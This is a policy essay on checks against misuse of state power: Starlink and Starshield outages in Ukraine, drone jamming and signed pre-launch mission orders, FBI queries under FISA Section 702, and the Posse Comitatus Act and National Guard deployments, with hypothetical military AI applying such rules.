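How long units lost service is easier to estimate. OSW dates the cut-off to 5 February and the Institute for the Study of War gives 1 February, probably because SpaceX tightened the restrictions in stages. In *How to complete Starlink verification*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promised service to everyone who had filed by the end of 3 February. Terminals filed on 4 and 5 February were due to start working overnight, and later applicants would wait up to 48 hours. If the ministry kept to this, a unit that missed the deadline by a day or two lost its connection for a day or so. A unit that applied only after its terminal failed lost its connection for up to two days, plus the time it took to find out what was wrong.

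Getting a terminal approved could take a long time. The ministry offered no way to check whether a terminal was on the list and would not explain how to appeal a refusal. A public lookup would have helped Ukrainian units find mistakes before a battle, but it might also have let Russians test stolen serial numbers. Civilians had more difficulty because Russian strikes on the power grid had overloaded service centers, where queues formed from early morning.

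Paperwork caused these false refusals, mostly in the first week. They would have done more harm if Russia had attacked on the day of the switch. But Ukraine chose the date and could expect the Russians to be more confused than its own forces. A state that introduces a check in peacetime could also run the list for a month without enforcing it, correcting any errors that would have blocked legitimate users.

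### A switch in somebody else's hands

Ukraine decides which terminals go on the list, but SpaceX controls the service and could cut it off even before the list existed. On several occasions, Ukrainian forces with valid orders found that a company or a foreign government could stop them.

In October 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that satellite terminals had failed as troops advanced into Russian-occupied territory. A report on the Greek site Euro2day says that the outages were worst around Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, and that one senior official called the consequences "catastrophic". Roman Sinitsyn, who coordinated donations of terminals for a Ukrainian charity, said SpaceX may have been blocking areas under Russian control to keep Russian troops off the service. The outages occurred in places that Ukraine had retaken so recently that it had not yet announced their recapture.

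If he was right, SpaceX authorized users by location, treating anyone on Russian-held ground as Russian. Under that system, Ukrainian troops were wrongly refused service where they were advancing because SpaceX's map was out of date. A Ukrainian general could have prevented these refusals by telling SpaceX where his troops were about to go, at some risk to the secrecy of the attack.

Reuters, however, reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during the counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has described a different episode in 2022, near Crimea. He wrote in September 2023 that Ukraine had asked him to activate Starlink all the way to Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and that he had refused because SpaceX would have become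 complicit in a major act of war. He said SpaceX had switched nothing off, because it had never provided coverage there. His biographer Walter Isaacson, who had first written that Musk ordered a shutdown, accepted the correction.

Musk objected to what Ukraine meant to do with the service, not to whether its request was genuine. His refusal was therefore a conduct limit, and a private citizen of another country imposed it. The same thing seems to have happened again in 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* quotes Zelenskyy as saying that he had asked Trump to allow Starlink over Russia. He had understood that SpaceX had already agreed, but Trump later told him that Musk had refused. Zelenskyy heard that Musk feared a major escalation.

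The most damaging episode started on the night of 14 October 2026, when Ukraine's military terminals began losing their signal without warning at speeds above about 160 kilometers an hour, according to NV's *Starshield satellite terminals resume operation while in motion* (2026). The terminals use Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, which had been exempt from earlier speed limits. Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors* reported that some dropped out at only 72 kilometers an hour. Ukraine lost drones and canceled missions. Babel reported Zelenskyy as saying that it also lost the ability to shoot down jet-powered Shaheds, long-range attack drones that only a fast interceptor can catch. Service above 400 kilometers an hour returned on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Starlink and Starshield operating at 400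 kph*.

Nobody has admitted giving the order. Banco and Slattery (2026) cited unnamed sources for the claim in their title, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal blamed Musk, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*. Musk said the US government makes such decisions for Starshield. Hegseth denied any American directive, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Ukraine did not have Starshield at all. The White House called the slowdown a technical malfunction. A senior European official told Arhirova (2026), in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*, that Ukraine still had no clear official explanation more than a week in.

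Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop striking Russian oil refineries. Even if the speed cap was meant as pressure, it couldn't affect long-range strikes inside Russia because neither service works there, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported by NV. The cap did hurt Ukraine's air defense and its campaign against Russian supply lines in occupied territory.

A speed cap slows authorized and unauthorized users alike, so it is not an authorization check. But the episode shows the risk of a check that depends on a server someone else controls. That party can refuse valid orders for its own reasons, and the state may not even find out whom to contact. The arrangement that gave Ukraine a very effective check in February also left it without reliable air defense for ten days in October. Trump's June memorandum addresses the same danger by demanding that no company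 be able to disable AI on which American forces depend.

### Where jamming breaks the link

Live approval of each strike requires a working connection until the approval is given. With an ordinary radio-controlled drone, the connection becomes harder to maintain as the drone nears its target.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone is listening to. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so in open air the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal is

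$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose that both transmit with equal power, and that the jammer sits beside a tank ten kilometers from the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives both equally strongly. A kilometer from the tank, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the operator's signal, and at 100 meters it is about 9,800 times stronger. The drone is also diving by then, and trees or hills may block what is left of the signal.

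Real radios resist jamming better than this because they change frequency and use directional antennas. Starlink does better still, partly because its dish points at the sky and picks up little from a jammer on the ground. A drone can also unroll a glass fiber behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Russian fiber-optic drone reached the outskirts of Kharkiv on 25 February. Fiber lets the operator watch and steer until impact, but the spool adds weight and limits the range.

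Onboard guidance is the main alternative. The operator flies the drone until he sees a target, then marks it on his screen. A small computer on the drone stores that patch of the image, finds it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the center. From then on the drone needs no radio signal, so jamming around the target no longer stops it. The method fails if smoke or a building hides the target, or if the software mistakes a similar shape for it.

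The best-known figures on how much this helps come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, whose *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 percent under manual control and about 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew needs an average of almost seven drones to hit a target under manual control and fewer than two with the software. These are estimates from a fast-changing war. Crews may also assign the better drones to better pilots or use them on easier targets, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

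In the method described above, a human chose the tank in both cases, and the software took over the flying afterward. Bondar's figures therefore don't measure what is lost by keeping a human in charge. A military could require a person to select every target and still get most of the gain, provided that the drone's camera can pick up the target before the jamming gets too strong. It could not get most of the gain if a person had to be able to call off the strike until the last second, unless the drone had a fiber-optic cable or a link that survived the jamming.

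| When a human must approve | What he knows about the target | What jamming near the target costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | Its type and rough location | Nothing |
| When the drone finds it | Which vehicle it is | Strikes where the link fails before the drone finds a target |
| Up to impact | Also whether anything has changed | Most strikes on well-jammed targets |

Short interruptions can matter too. During the October restrictions, drones flying at 110 to 120 kilometers an hour lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation*. A drone travels 300 to 670 meters in that time. Losing contact does little harm over empty fields, but a drone that has to wait for approval during the gap may fly past its target.

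A live link also gives an army abilities it would otherwise lack. In *Tethered to Starlink*, Kuragina (2026) credits SpaceX's satellites with letting Ukrainian drones hit moving objects dozens or even hundreds of kilometers behind the front. A drone with only a set of coordinates can't chase a truck. As long as operators need the link to find the truck, having them approve the strike over the same link puts the army at almost no disadvantage. Advocates of nuclear codes made the same argument when they said the code could be sent with the order. The argument fails for drones once they can find trucks by themselves.

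### Signing the order before takeoff

Pre-launch authorization moves the check to the ground, where nobody is jamming it and there is time to fix a mistake. Suppose a brigade commander wants to stop armored vehicles from using a supply road tonight. One workable design would be as follows.

1. His staff write a mission order. It names six drones by serial number, an eight-kilometer stretch of road, a period from 22:00 to 23:30, and armored vehicles as the only permitted target. It also states what a drone should do if it loses contact.
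2. The commander signs the order with a secret digital key. If anyone changes a single character afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. Before takeoff, each drone checks the signature. It also checks that this officer may give orders for that area, that its own serial number is in the order, and that nobody has used the order before. If something fails, the crew can call headquarters and get a corrected order.
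4. In flight, the drone compares its position, its clock and what its camera sees with the order. Outside the road or the time window, the warhead stays locked.
5. If the link fails after the operator has marked a vehicle, the drone carries on and hits it. If he hasn't marked one, the drone does what the order states. A cautious order sends it home. A bolder one lets it search the road for an armored vehicle and attack without asking.
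6. At 23:30 the authority expires. Any drone still in the air goes back, or lands and disables its warhead.

The arrangement resembles predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons, except that it covers only one mission and expires automatically. An enemy who captures one of these drones can use it on at most eight kilometers of road for ninety minutes. A colonel who steals the whole unit faces the same limits unless he can sign orders or rewrite the software.

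The check can still go wrong in flight. A drone usually gets its position from satellite navigation, which Russia both jams and fakes. A false position could cause the drone to abandon a valid order because it appears to have left the road or, much worse, to treat a village as part of the road. Comparing the camera's view with stored maps would help. The commander also cannot change the order while the link is down. If a column of refugees turns onto the road at 22:40, the drones must tell tractors from armored vehicles without him.

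US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has requirements that look much like steps 4 to 6. The current text, from January 2023, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else to break off or get further input from its operator. The 2012 text it replaced was stricter about lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft, a category that includes a drone whose operator marks each target. If communications failed, such a weapon was not to select and attack anything that an authorized operator had not already selected. That rule would permit the cautious order in step 5 but not the bold one.

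The directive is weaker on steps 2 and 3. It calls for tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorized interference. But it doesn't require a signed order, a list of officers, or any particular proof that the person activating the weapon is authorized to do so.

It also does not require live approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it allows such weapons, subject in most cases to a review by senior officials. A commander can meet its requirement for appropriate human judgment when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 also describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones in which AI does so while humans monitor, according to NDTV. A human who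 only monitors cannot intervene once the link is lost, so the only remaining limits would be those in the order.

### What a live approver is for

A rule requiring live human approval of each strike is a conduct limit, since it would stop even a fully authorized brigade commander from attacking a vehicle that nobody has looked at. An enemy without such a rule can strike in places where jamming prevents the rule-abiding side from getting approval. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare is a limit of this type.

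Engineers could build a similar-looking system that does check authorization. A drone might need a coded signal from headquarters every ten minutes to confirm that the legitimate command still controls it, and return home if the signal stops. The signal would carry no information about the target. It would protect against a stolen control station better than a mission order that lasts until 23:30, but the enemy could force the drones home by jamming it. Shortening the interval would improve the protection but make jamming easier, as would making the mission order expire sooner.

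Live approval is worded as a conduct limit, but it also requires many operators, any of whom can refuse to fire on a crowd in the capital. Armies that drop live approval to counter foreign jamming will therefore lose some protection against the coups that Forethought worries about, even if every signature check works.

A domestic-use limit could require live approval only for operations inside the country. The approval links would usually work there, because protesters rarely have military jammers, and the rule would not hinder forces fighting abroad. It would be harder to apply in Ukraine, where the front line runs through the country. A rule for the whole national territory would have covered almost every drone strike near the front. The limit would have to follow the front line instead, and somebody would have to keep that map more current than the one that may have cut off Ukrainian troops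 in 2022.

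## Foreign surveillance and the protection of Americans under Section 702

The best-documented dispute over whether protecting citizens weakens a state against foreigners concerns American surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone, email and cloud companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the dispute is about when the agencies may search for the Americans' messages. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, but existing court orders keep the program running under the same rules until March 2027.

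### From a foreign target to an American's email

If a hacker in Minsk has been writing to an engineer at a water company in Ohio, the FBI could end up reading the engineer's messages.

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and their procedures for getting it. The court has approved four kinds, which cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. It does not approve individual targets.
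2. The National Security Agency (NSA) selects the hacker's email address. It must reasonably believe that he is abroad, that he is likely to have foreign intelligence, and that he is not a "US person". That term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and some associations.
3. The email provider hands over the hacker's messages, including those to and from the engineer. The agencies call this incidental collection. They don't get the rest of the engineer's mail.
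4. An FBI agent types the engineer's address into a database of messages already collected. This is a query for an American, and it collects nothing new.

The agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI receives messages only for the targets connected to one of its own full national security investigations, which are about 3 percent of all targets.

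Any query must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be supported by specific facts showing that it is likely to do so, and be no broader than necessary. A query about an American also needs a written reason and advance approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer, but no judge sees the request. So far the FBI has left these approvals to its lawyers.

This is a limit on domestic use, with an authorization check. It slows the FBI when agents want to look up the engineer, but the NSA can still read everything the hacker writes.

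### Protesters, donors and a congressman

FBI staff used to search for Americans with much less supervision. They looked for information on defendants in the January 6 Capitol attack, the 2020 George Floyd protests, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The surveillance court found tens of thousands of improper searches in 2017 and 2018 alone, according to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*.

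The FBI also ran a search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to a court opinion that the government released in 2023, the analyst who ran the search believed foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers found a sufficient foreign connection for only eight of the search terms.

These searches came from employees with valid access to the database, so an identity check would have let them through. Congress responded in April 2024 by passing the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which made several of the FBI's earlier fixes mandatory and added others. Besides the written reason and advance approval, the act requires annual training and bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The FBI's software must leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it. The Justice Department must audit every FBI query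 about an American within 180 days. The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about elected officials, candidates and the media, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

The rules seem to have worked fairly well. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that 98.5 percent of the FBI's queries for Americans complied in the first months after the act (*Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, 2026). Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general also found much less misuse, but had reviewed only one year and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

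### What the yearly counts leave out

| Twelve months to November | FBI queries for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the fall in searches came before the 2024 act, and much of it had little to do with restraint. About 1.9 million of the search terms in 2021 concerned possible victims of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, according to that year's official transparency report.

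The counting method also changed. The FBI first reported 3.4 million queries for 2021 and later revised the figure to 2.97 million, as Reason points out. Starting with the 2022 figures, the FBI counts each search term, such as an email address, only once, however often agents search for it. One person with ten addresses and phone numbers can still count ten times. Agents can run many searches together in a "batch job", and if one of fifty search terms belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The table therefore doesn't show how many Americans the FBI looked up.

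The counts for 2024 and 2025 have a more serious gap because they omit searches made with a filter in an FBI database. The filter let an agent choose a foreign target's email address, see a list of everyone who had written to it, and click on a name to read that person's messages. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter rules, the FBI didn't treat these searches as queries, and it didn't count them, record reasons for them or get approval. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, but the FBI didn't switch it off until early 2025, Just Security reports.

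The oversight board's staff thought the filter had probably done little harm to privacy, because in most cases an agent could already see the same messages through the original search. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that most of the filtered searches would probably have complied anyway, but that nobody has the data to confirm it. But in a 2026 ruling that is still secret, the surveillance court reportedly held that using such filters to find information on Americans counts as a query. The ruling covers tools at the CIA and the NSA as well as the FBI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

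The software offered another route to the same messages that bypassed the approval step, and the people who ran the software decided that the approval rule didn't apply to that route.

### Has the fall cost any intelligence?

Officials often defend Section 702 by citing the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which the rules on queries for Americans do not restrict. NSA reporting from the program contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that losing the authority would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

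There is less evidence about the queries themselves. Officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that queries for Americans had helped avert several threats to life and infrastructure. The staff thought the new rules were deterring unnecessary queries, but officials also attributed the 87 percent fall in queries since 2023 to paperwork, weariness with audits and agents' fear for their careers. The staff warned that making fewer queries could cause the FBI to miss threats, but their key findings named none that it had missed.

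The cost formula for authorization checks leaves out valid orders that people never give because they are afraid of getting into trouble. These orders are very hard to count, since an agent who decides against a search leaves no record of that decision.

The share of queries that found anything is a rough measure of how useful the extra queries were. The Record reports about 38 percent for 2024 and 28 percent for 2025, or roughly 2,100 successful queries each year. The FBI therefore ran a third more queries in 2025, but about the same number found anything. A query that finds nothing can still be useful, for example if it clears someone who shares a terrorist's name.

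The same arithmetic is less reassuring about the larger drop before 2024. If even one in ten of the 57,094 queries in 2023 found something, the number of successful queries has since fallen by more than half. Some of the missing results may have mattered a great deal, or none may have. The fall in queries is therefore good evidence that the rules changed what agents do, but we can't infer much from it about whether intelligence was lost.

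### A judge's approval

Privacy groups want the government to get a warrant or other court order before it searches for an American's messages. The agencies answer that this would dramatically slow urgent investigations.

The oversight board split three to two in 2023 over whether the surveillance court should approve searches for information about Americans. The three Democratic members wanted court approval, and wrote that officials had given them little justification for the value of nearly five million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022. The two Republican members thought the searches had proved their worth and that the majority's proposals would cripple the program's ability to prevent attacks inside the country. Neither side had a measured success rate. The majority relied on how few good examples it had seen for so many searches, while the minority gave more weight to the harm a single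 missed attack could do.

By 2026, Beth Williams, one of the dissenters, was the board's only remaining member. Her staff produced that year's report without a vote by a full board, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report's warning about missed threats therefore comes from the side that had already opposed court approval.

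The claim about delay is believable. The court issued 278 orders in 2025 for surveillance that requires individual approval. A separate warrant for each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms would have required almost 27 times as many orders, although one warrant could cover several terms for the same person. If agents could search freely and needed a judge's approval only to read the results, they would have filed about 2,100 applications, or about six a day, which a court could handle with more judges and staff.

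An emergency exception would reduce the danger further. FBI lawyers must approve batch jobs in advance unless there is an emergency, and the bureau reported that it did not use that exception in 2025. This suggests waiting for a lawyer rarely mattered, at least for batch jobs, but a judge's approval would take longer.

The standard of proof may be a bigger problem than the delay. A warrant normally requires probable cause, and an agent who has found the Ohio engineer's address in a hacker's mailbox doesn't yet know whether he is an accomplice, a victim or a stranger who received a fraudulent email. The search might show which, but under a warrant rule the agent would need much of the answer before searching. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, and an agent can't show probable cause against somebody who has done nothing wrong.

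Congress could let victims consent to a search, or have judges apply the existing test instead of requiring probable cause. An FBI lawyer already applies that test, so having a judge apply it would add independent review and some delay but would not require more evidence.

### Renewal in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and President Trump wanted Congress to renew it without changes. After a five-year renewal failed in the House, Congress extended the law by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI queries, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A second short extension moved the deadline to 12 June.

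On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. Six days later the House rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and the law lapsed.

Congress had reportedly been close to a three-year renewal deal until Trump announced that he would make Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that Pulte would use the collected messages for political or personal purposes, according to Engadget. Trump later nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, instead. Some members opposed renewal without a warrant rule, regardless of who held the post. But the episode suggests that weak protections for Americans can endanger a surveillance power aimed at foreigners, because legislators who expect officials to misuse it may refuse to renew it.

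The lapse has done little damage so far. The surveillance court reapproved the program in March 2026, and that approval remains valid until 17 March 2027. Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone. He was more worried that companies might refuse to cooperate. The government can ask the surveillance court to force them to, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

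If Congress hasn't acted by March, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had 606 such targets in 2025, compared with about 350,000 under Section 702. The change would severely limit spying on foreigners, even though the dispute was about protecting Americans. Two Republican committee chairmen have already asked the administration to look for alternatives, including an executive order.

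The law was still awaiting renewal on 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different" law if the matter waits until 2027.

### Foreign agents inside the country and data for sale

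Section 702 protects people based on where they are as well as who they are. If a foreign hacker flies from Minsk to Chicago, the agencies may no longer target him under Section 702, and the FBI needs an individual court order. An American who spies for a foreign government gets the same protection wherever he is.

The government can still surveil both under individual orders, which covered 606 people and groups in 2025, 557 of them foreign and 49 US persons. The restriction hinders the FBI earlier, when it suspects someone but can't yet show probable cause. A foreign intelligence service that knows the rules therefore has a reason to work through people inside the United States.

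Government agencies can buy personal information that companies collect and resell. Section 702's query rules don't cover this data because they apply only to messages collected under Section 702. An FBI agent needs a lawyer's approval to search for the engineer in that database, but this requirement doesn't apply to records the bureau has bought. Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole and want Congress to close it along with any renewal. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the issue "has nothing to do with this authority".

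He is right about the statute, but its protection for citizens is weaker if officials can buy similar information. Banning the purchase of Americans' data could also reduce intelligence on foreigners. Commercial records don't always show a person's nationality, so agencies might have to give up some data on foreigners to be sure of excluding Americans.

### When AI reads everything already collected

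Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups warned congressional leaders in November 2026 that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyze Americans' data at scale. The groups said such analysis can reveal people's habits, associations and beliefs.

The query rules assume that somebody decides to look up a particular American. This is a fair assumption with human analysts, who can't read all the messages of 350,000 targets, so most of what Americans wrote to those targets stays unread unless someone searches for it. A language model could read every message as it arrived, summarize it and note who knew whom.

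An analyst might then ask which people in the United States seem to be helping the hacker in Minsk. The question contains no American's name or address, but the answer could be a list of Americans with a summary of what each had written. The FBI's filter raised much the same question about whether such a search counts as a query for an American. If the surveillance court's reported ruling stands and judges extend it to AI, the analyst will need approval. Otherwise the official count of queries for Americans could fall to zero while software reads far more of Americans' messages than agents ever did.

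The ban on unlawful AI surveillance in Trump's June memorandum doesn't settle the matter, because the agencies collected these messages lawfully. Anthropic's contract terms go further and ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

The check could be applied to the results of a search instead of the search itself. The NSA already does something similar in its written reports, usually replacing an American's name with a phrase such as "a US person". An official who needs the name has to ask for it and give a reason. An AI system could read all the messages, report the hacker's plans in full, and hide the identity of any American until someone approved its release. Analysts would lose no information about the foreigner and would have to wait only for the American's name.

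This kind of approval step can handle large numbers of identities. The NSA released 24,487 American identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

AI masking would sometimes fail. The software would have to guess who is American from a phone number, a language or a remark that suggests where someone is, so a foreign agent with an American number might stay hidden too long. A summary can also identify someone without naming him, as "the chief engineer of the only water company in the county" would. Purchased data increases this risk, since an AI system could match an unnamed person's movements and contacts with commercial records and work out who he is. To prevent that, the approval rule would have to cover everything the system can read, including data the government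 has bought.

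## Soldiers and military AI used inside the country

A rule against using armed force against the country's own population seems to hinder defense against a foreign enemy less than any other limit, because an invading army isn't part of that population. American law has had a version of this rule since 1878, and President Trump's use of troops in American cities in 2025 led to several court rulings on it.

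### The ban and its exceptions

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to "execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. A posse comitatus is a group of people a sheriff calls out to help enforce the law. Judge Charles Breyer recounts the act's history in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Federal troops had guarded polling places in the South so that former slaves could vote, and Southern Democrats wanted the troops removed. The bill's sponsor, William Kimmel, also warned that a president who controlled the army could provoke resistance and then use it as an excuse for force.

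The act bans law enforcement only by the services it lists. Drones that belonged to immigration agents or a city police force would fall outside it. So do National Guard troops, the part-time soldiers of each state, as long as their governor commands them. The act applies once the president "federalizes" them, or takes them into federal service. Minutes after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's deployment in Chicago, Louisiana's governor announced that he would send hundreds of Guard troops into New Orleans, as Lonsdorf (2025) reported in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission*.

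The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops inside the country in three situations:

1. a state's legislature or governor asks for them;
2. he determines that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts;
3. he determines that violence or conspiracy is depriving people of a constitutional right, and that the state can't or won't protect them.

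In the first situation someone else has to ask, but in the other two the president decides himself whether the conditions are met. A 1792 forerunner of the second provision required a judge to find first that the courts couldn't enforce the law, but Congress later removed that step.

Trump used a different statute, Section 12406, for his 2025 deployments to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. The statute lets the president federalize the Guard if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

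### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump federalized California's National Guard against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes. Hegseth called up 2,000 members that night and 2,000 more two days later, and sent about 700 Marines. California sued, arguing that Trump had no right to take command of the Guard, which is a question of authorization, or to use the troops for law enforcement, which is a question of domestic use.

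Breyer decided the second question after a three-day trial. The troops' training slides listed twelve forbidden tasks, but Pentagon leaders orally allowed four of them (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) if the troops were protecting federal property, staff or functions. In an email, the Army also told other agencies to write "protection" instead of "security" when they requested troops. The Army would turn down any task that they couldn't describe as protection.

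The force answered 64 such requests. More than 300 troops went to a raid on a marijuana farm in Mecca, over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles. They outnumbered the federal agents there, and nobody had identified a specific threat. By 2 September, 87 days into the deployment, only 300 of the 4,000 Guard members remained. That day, Breyer ruled that the government had willfully violated the act and forbade further violations in California, though the troops could still guard federal buildings. Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer’s Newsom v. Trump Ruling*, notes that the order was subject to a ten-day stay and argues that it left critical legal questions unanswered.

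The dispute over who commanded the Guard took much longer to resolve. Breyer ordered Trump to return control to Newsom in June, but on 19 June the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, let the deployment continue. It held that judges may ask only whether the president's decision had a plausible basis in fact and law and fell within a "range of honest judgment". In October, the court restated this test in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025) and applied it to Portland, where Trump had called up 200 Guard members to protect an immigration building. It again sided with him. The Justice Department later admitted that some of the data behind the Portland ruling was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

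Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois National Guard for deployment in Chicago on 4 October 2025 and brought in Texas troops the next day. The ACLU of Illinois (2025) counts 500 troops in total. A judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and on 23 December the Supreme Court refused, six to three, to lift the block, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

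In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court thought that "regular forces", in a provision for calling up the National Guard, likely meant the regular military. On that reading, the president can use the provision only if he is unable to execute the laws with the regular military. Because the military usually may not execute the laws, he must first identify an exception that would let it do so. Trump had named no such law and relied on an inherent power to protect federal staff and property, which the government has long said is not executing the laws. The ruling was preliminary, and the majority left open how far judges may review the president's findings.

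Trump withdrew the troops from all three states by January 2026, according to KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard* (2026). On 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the Los Angeles call-up was unlawful. The majority wrote that a rebellion means a "violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole", and that Trump's claim of one fell outside the range of honest judgment. The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling, but the judges refused, partly because a party could otherwise escape a binding precedent and raise the same arguments later, according to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). The dissenting judge would have let the administration drop the appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was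 unlawful, court rules*. A separate deployment in Washington, under another law, was still running.

These cases offer some direct evidence on whether authorization checks weaken defense against foreign adversaries. When the government argued that Breyer's order would do harm, it cited the danger to federal property and staff and did not mention any foreign enemy. But no foreign enemy was attacking Los Angeles, so the cases can't show how the rule would work if one were.

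### Four checks for a machine

An AI-run unit under a similar rule would have to answer four questions before acting. Is it inside the country? Who is the target? Is the task law enforcement, defense against an attack, or guarding a fixed place? If the rule forbids the task, has someone with the authority to lift the ban done so?

Suppose a unit of forty drones, equipped with loudspeakers, tear gas and weapons, is stationed in a port city. A crowd of 3,000 blocks the street outside the federal courthouse, and the president orders the unit to disperse it.

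The unit's map shows that it is inside the country. It has no evidence that anyone in the crowd is a foreign soldier, so it treats them all as protected. The order is for crowd control, which is on the banned list, and comes with a memo stating that the purpose is "protection of federal functions". Software that only looked for the word "protection" would have let through every request in Los Angeles that followed the Army's coaching. Requiring a named statute would make the software refuse this order but still let the unit guard the courthouse doors.

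The president could then sign a finding under the Insurrection Act, and the unit would go ahead. The refusal would last only until he signed it, because the same person can give the order and lift the ban. For the limit to bind the president, its designer would have to require another official's signature.

In Los Angeles, the troops' instructors could override the written list by word of mouth. The Army had trained the troops to report violations but had no known reports from them. Military AI would have an advantage here because software can require a signature for any change to the list, which would at least leave a record of who made it. That protection disappears if the people who can change the list can also replace the software.

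That night, six foreign soldiers in work clothes land from a boat. They plan to blow up three electrical substations that supply the naval base. The location is the same, but the task is now defense against an armed attack, which a sensible rule would allow without a special order.

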